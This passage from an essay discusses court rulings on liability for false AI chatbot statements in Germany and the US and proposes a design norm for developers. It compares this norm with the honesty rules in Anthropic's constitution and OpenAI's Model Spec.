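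PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that where the AI summary expressed an opinion, the judges gave it less protection because it came from an algorithm and expressed no person's conviction. So they treated Google as having made a statement that nobody believed. This fits Lackey's account of assertion better than one that requires belief, although the court was applying German law, not choosing between norms.

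The ruling is an interim injunction, and it went against Google on most but not all of the disputed statements. Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reports that Google plans to appeal. The ruling also doesn't make every AI summary the provider's own speech. On 1 June, a Berlin court considered summaries that named cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), it held that Google was not using the brands in its own commercial communication, because users would see the text as a summary of other websites and every statement had a supporting link.

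Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the two courts' views of what a search engine does. But the cases differed in law and fact, and the summaries in the Berlin case largely stayed within their sources. A speaker who says "The museum's catalogue gives 9 June" is likewise responsible for reporting the catalogue correctly, not for whether the date is right. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) lists other German rulings in line with the Munich decision, including one from Hamburg in September 2025 about a chatbot's fabrication.

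American law has been kinder to developers so far. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. On 19 May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. It gave several independent reasons:

- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he soon established that the story was untrue.
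- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk.
- He had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

The first reason nearly implies that there was no assertion, at least to this reader. Its strength depends on the facts of each case. ChatGPT had given its warnings in the same conversation and about the same document, so they hedged the claim more than a standing notice would. The Munich court, by contrast, found no sign in Google's summary that its contents might be unreliable, and held that whoever makes a self-contained statement isn't excused because readers could check it.

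The second reason again concerns sentences that the developer has never seen. American public figures who sue for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Normally, no one at a developer has any view about a sentence that a model has just composed. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements made by its AI tools. Google failed in July to have the case thrown out, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), but that decision doesn't establish that Google is liable.

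*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory for proving actual malice, which relies on the chatbot's alleged output about what Google knew. That output would be poor evidence by itself, since a system that produces false claims about Starbuck can also produce them about Google. A specific complaint is better evidence, because a company that has received one can no longer say it had no reason to doubt the disputed sentence. In Munich, the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, and a search eight days later still produced a similar summary.

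### A norm for designers

These difficulties suggest applying the norm to a decision that people at the company make. A design norm would require developers to build a system whose unhedged answers express knowledge. It applies whether or not chatbots assert anything, because it concerns what the developer builds and releases. It also doesn't depend on anybody having seen the sentence about the 60 days.

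The norm requires more than accuracy. A chatbot that always answered "30 days" because most shops allow 30 would be like the model that guesses painters' nationalities from their names. However often it was right, its answers wouldn't depend on the policy the customer is asking about. The shop can test for this by changing the number of days in its policy and asking the chatbot again.

It also divides the work between the two companies. The model's developer can't know the shop's refund rule, but it can train the model to follow the documents it receives and to indicate when they don't contain an answer. The shop can supply its current policy and test the model on the questions customers are bound to ask, even though it can't retrain the model. The Hamm court reasoned similarly, saying that even if the company had been liable only for negligence, it should have foreseen that patients would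 ask about the doctors' qualifications and that the chatbot might invent an answer.

After the complaint, the company told the chatbot to answer such questions neutrally and added a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The judges took this as proof that prevention was easy. The filter was also a crude form of over-abstention, because it would suppress true statements about other doctors, past or present, whom the company had advertised as specialists. A design norm that only forbade unfounded answers would allow the filter, so the norm also needs to require the system to give well-founded answers when people need them.

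Some errors are bound to occur, so a workable version of the norm has to allow some rate of failure. A shop that complied with it might still mislead a customer. If the shop then refused her a refund on the grounds that its chatbot was generally reliable, she would lose money because of an error the norm allows.

Making the shop honour what its chatbot said puts the cost of errors on a party that can reduce it. If the chatbot answers 10,000 questions about refunds, gets 1% wrong, and each mistake costs the shop 80 dollars, the shop loses 8,000 dollars. It therefore has a reason to buy any check that would prevent those errors for less. The incentive is weaker for a developer whose model gives a stranger the wrong birthday, because the stranger will rarely suffer a loss that she can prove.

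### What developers ask of their models

Developers publish rules that resemble a design norm, although they address many of them to the model. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct that the company wants its model to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The passages below are from the constitution and from the Model Spec's 2025 editions:

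| Document | What the model should do | Closest philosophical norm |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Sincerely assert only what it believes to be true | Belief norm |
| Constitution | Hold uncertainty that fits the evidence and reasoning | Reasonable-belief norm |
| Constitution | Convey no more or less confidence than it has | Van Elswyk's positional norm |
| Constitution | Acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know | Secondary form of the knowledge norm |
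| Model Spec | Avoid intentionally untrue statements | Belief norm, roughly |
| Model Spec | Express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does | A norm that varies with the listener's needs, such as Goldberg's |
| Model Spec | Prefer a confident right answer, then a hedged right one, no answer, a hedged wrong one and a confident wrong one | Truth norm, with a scoring rule |

Anthropic's rule about belief does not require the belief to be true, so if the support chatbot's internal representations favoured 60 days, it could wrongly say 60 days and still comply. The requirement to fit the evidence protects the customer better, because a chatbot that had been given the shop's policy would have had no grounds for saying 60. Neither passage covers a policy page that is out of date.

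The constitution's honesty rules apply to *sincere* assertions, so they don't cover role-play or persuasive essays that a user has requested. The rules also presuppose that Claude can assert and believe things, which Butlin and Viebahn, Almotahari and Mallory would dispute for the models they discuss. These writers could still read the rules as instructing Anthropic's engineers to build a model whose unhedged answers match what its internal states represent as true.

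OpenAI's ranking doesn't depend on beliefs, because anyone with an answer key can apply it. But it only puts the results in order, without specifying how much worse one is than the next. If a confident right answer scored 4, no answer 2 and a confident wrong answer 0, a confident answer would score better on average than abstaining whenever the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. If the wrong answer scored −10 instead, the threshold would be about 86%. Both scales fit the ranking, and so would a scale with a threshold of 1% or 99%.
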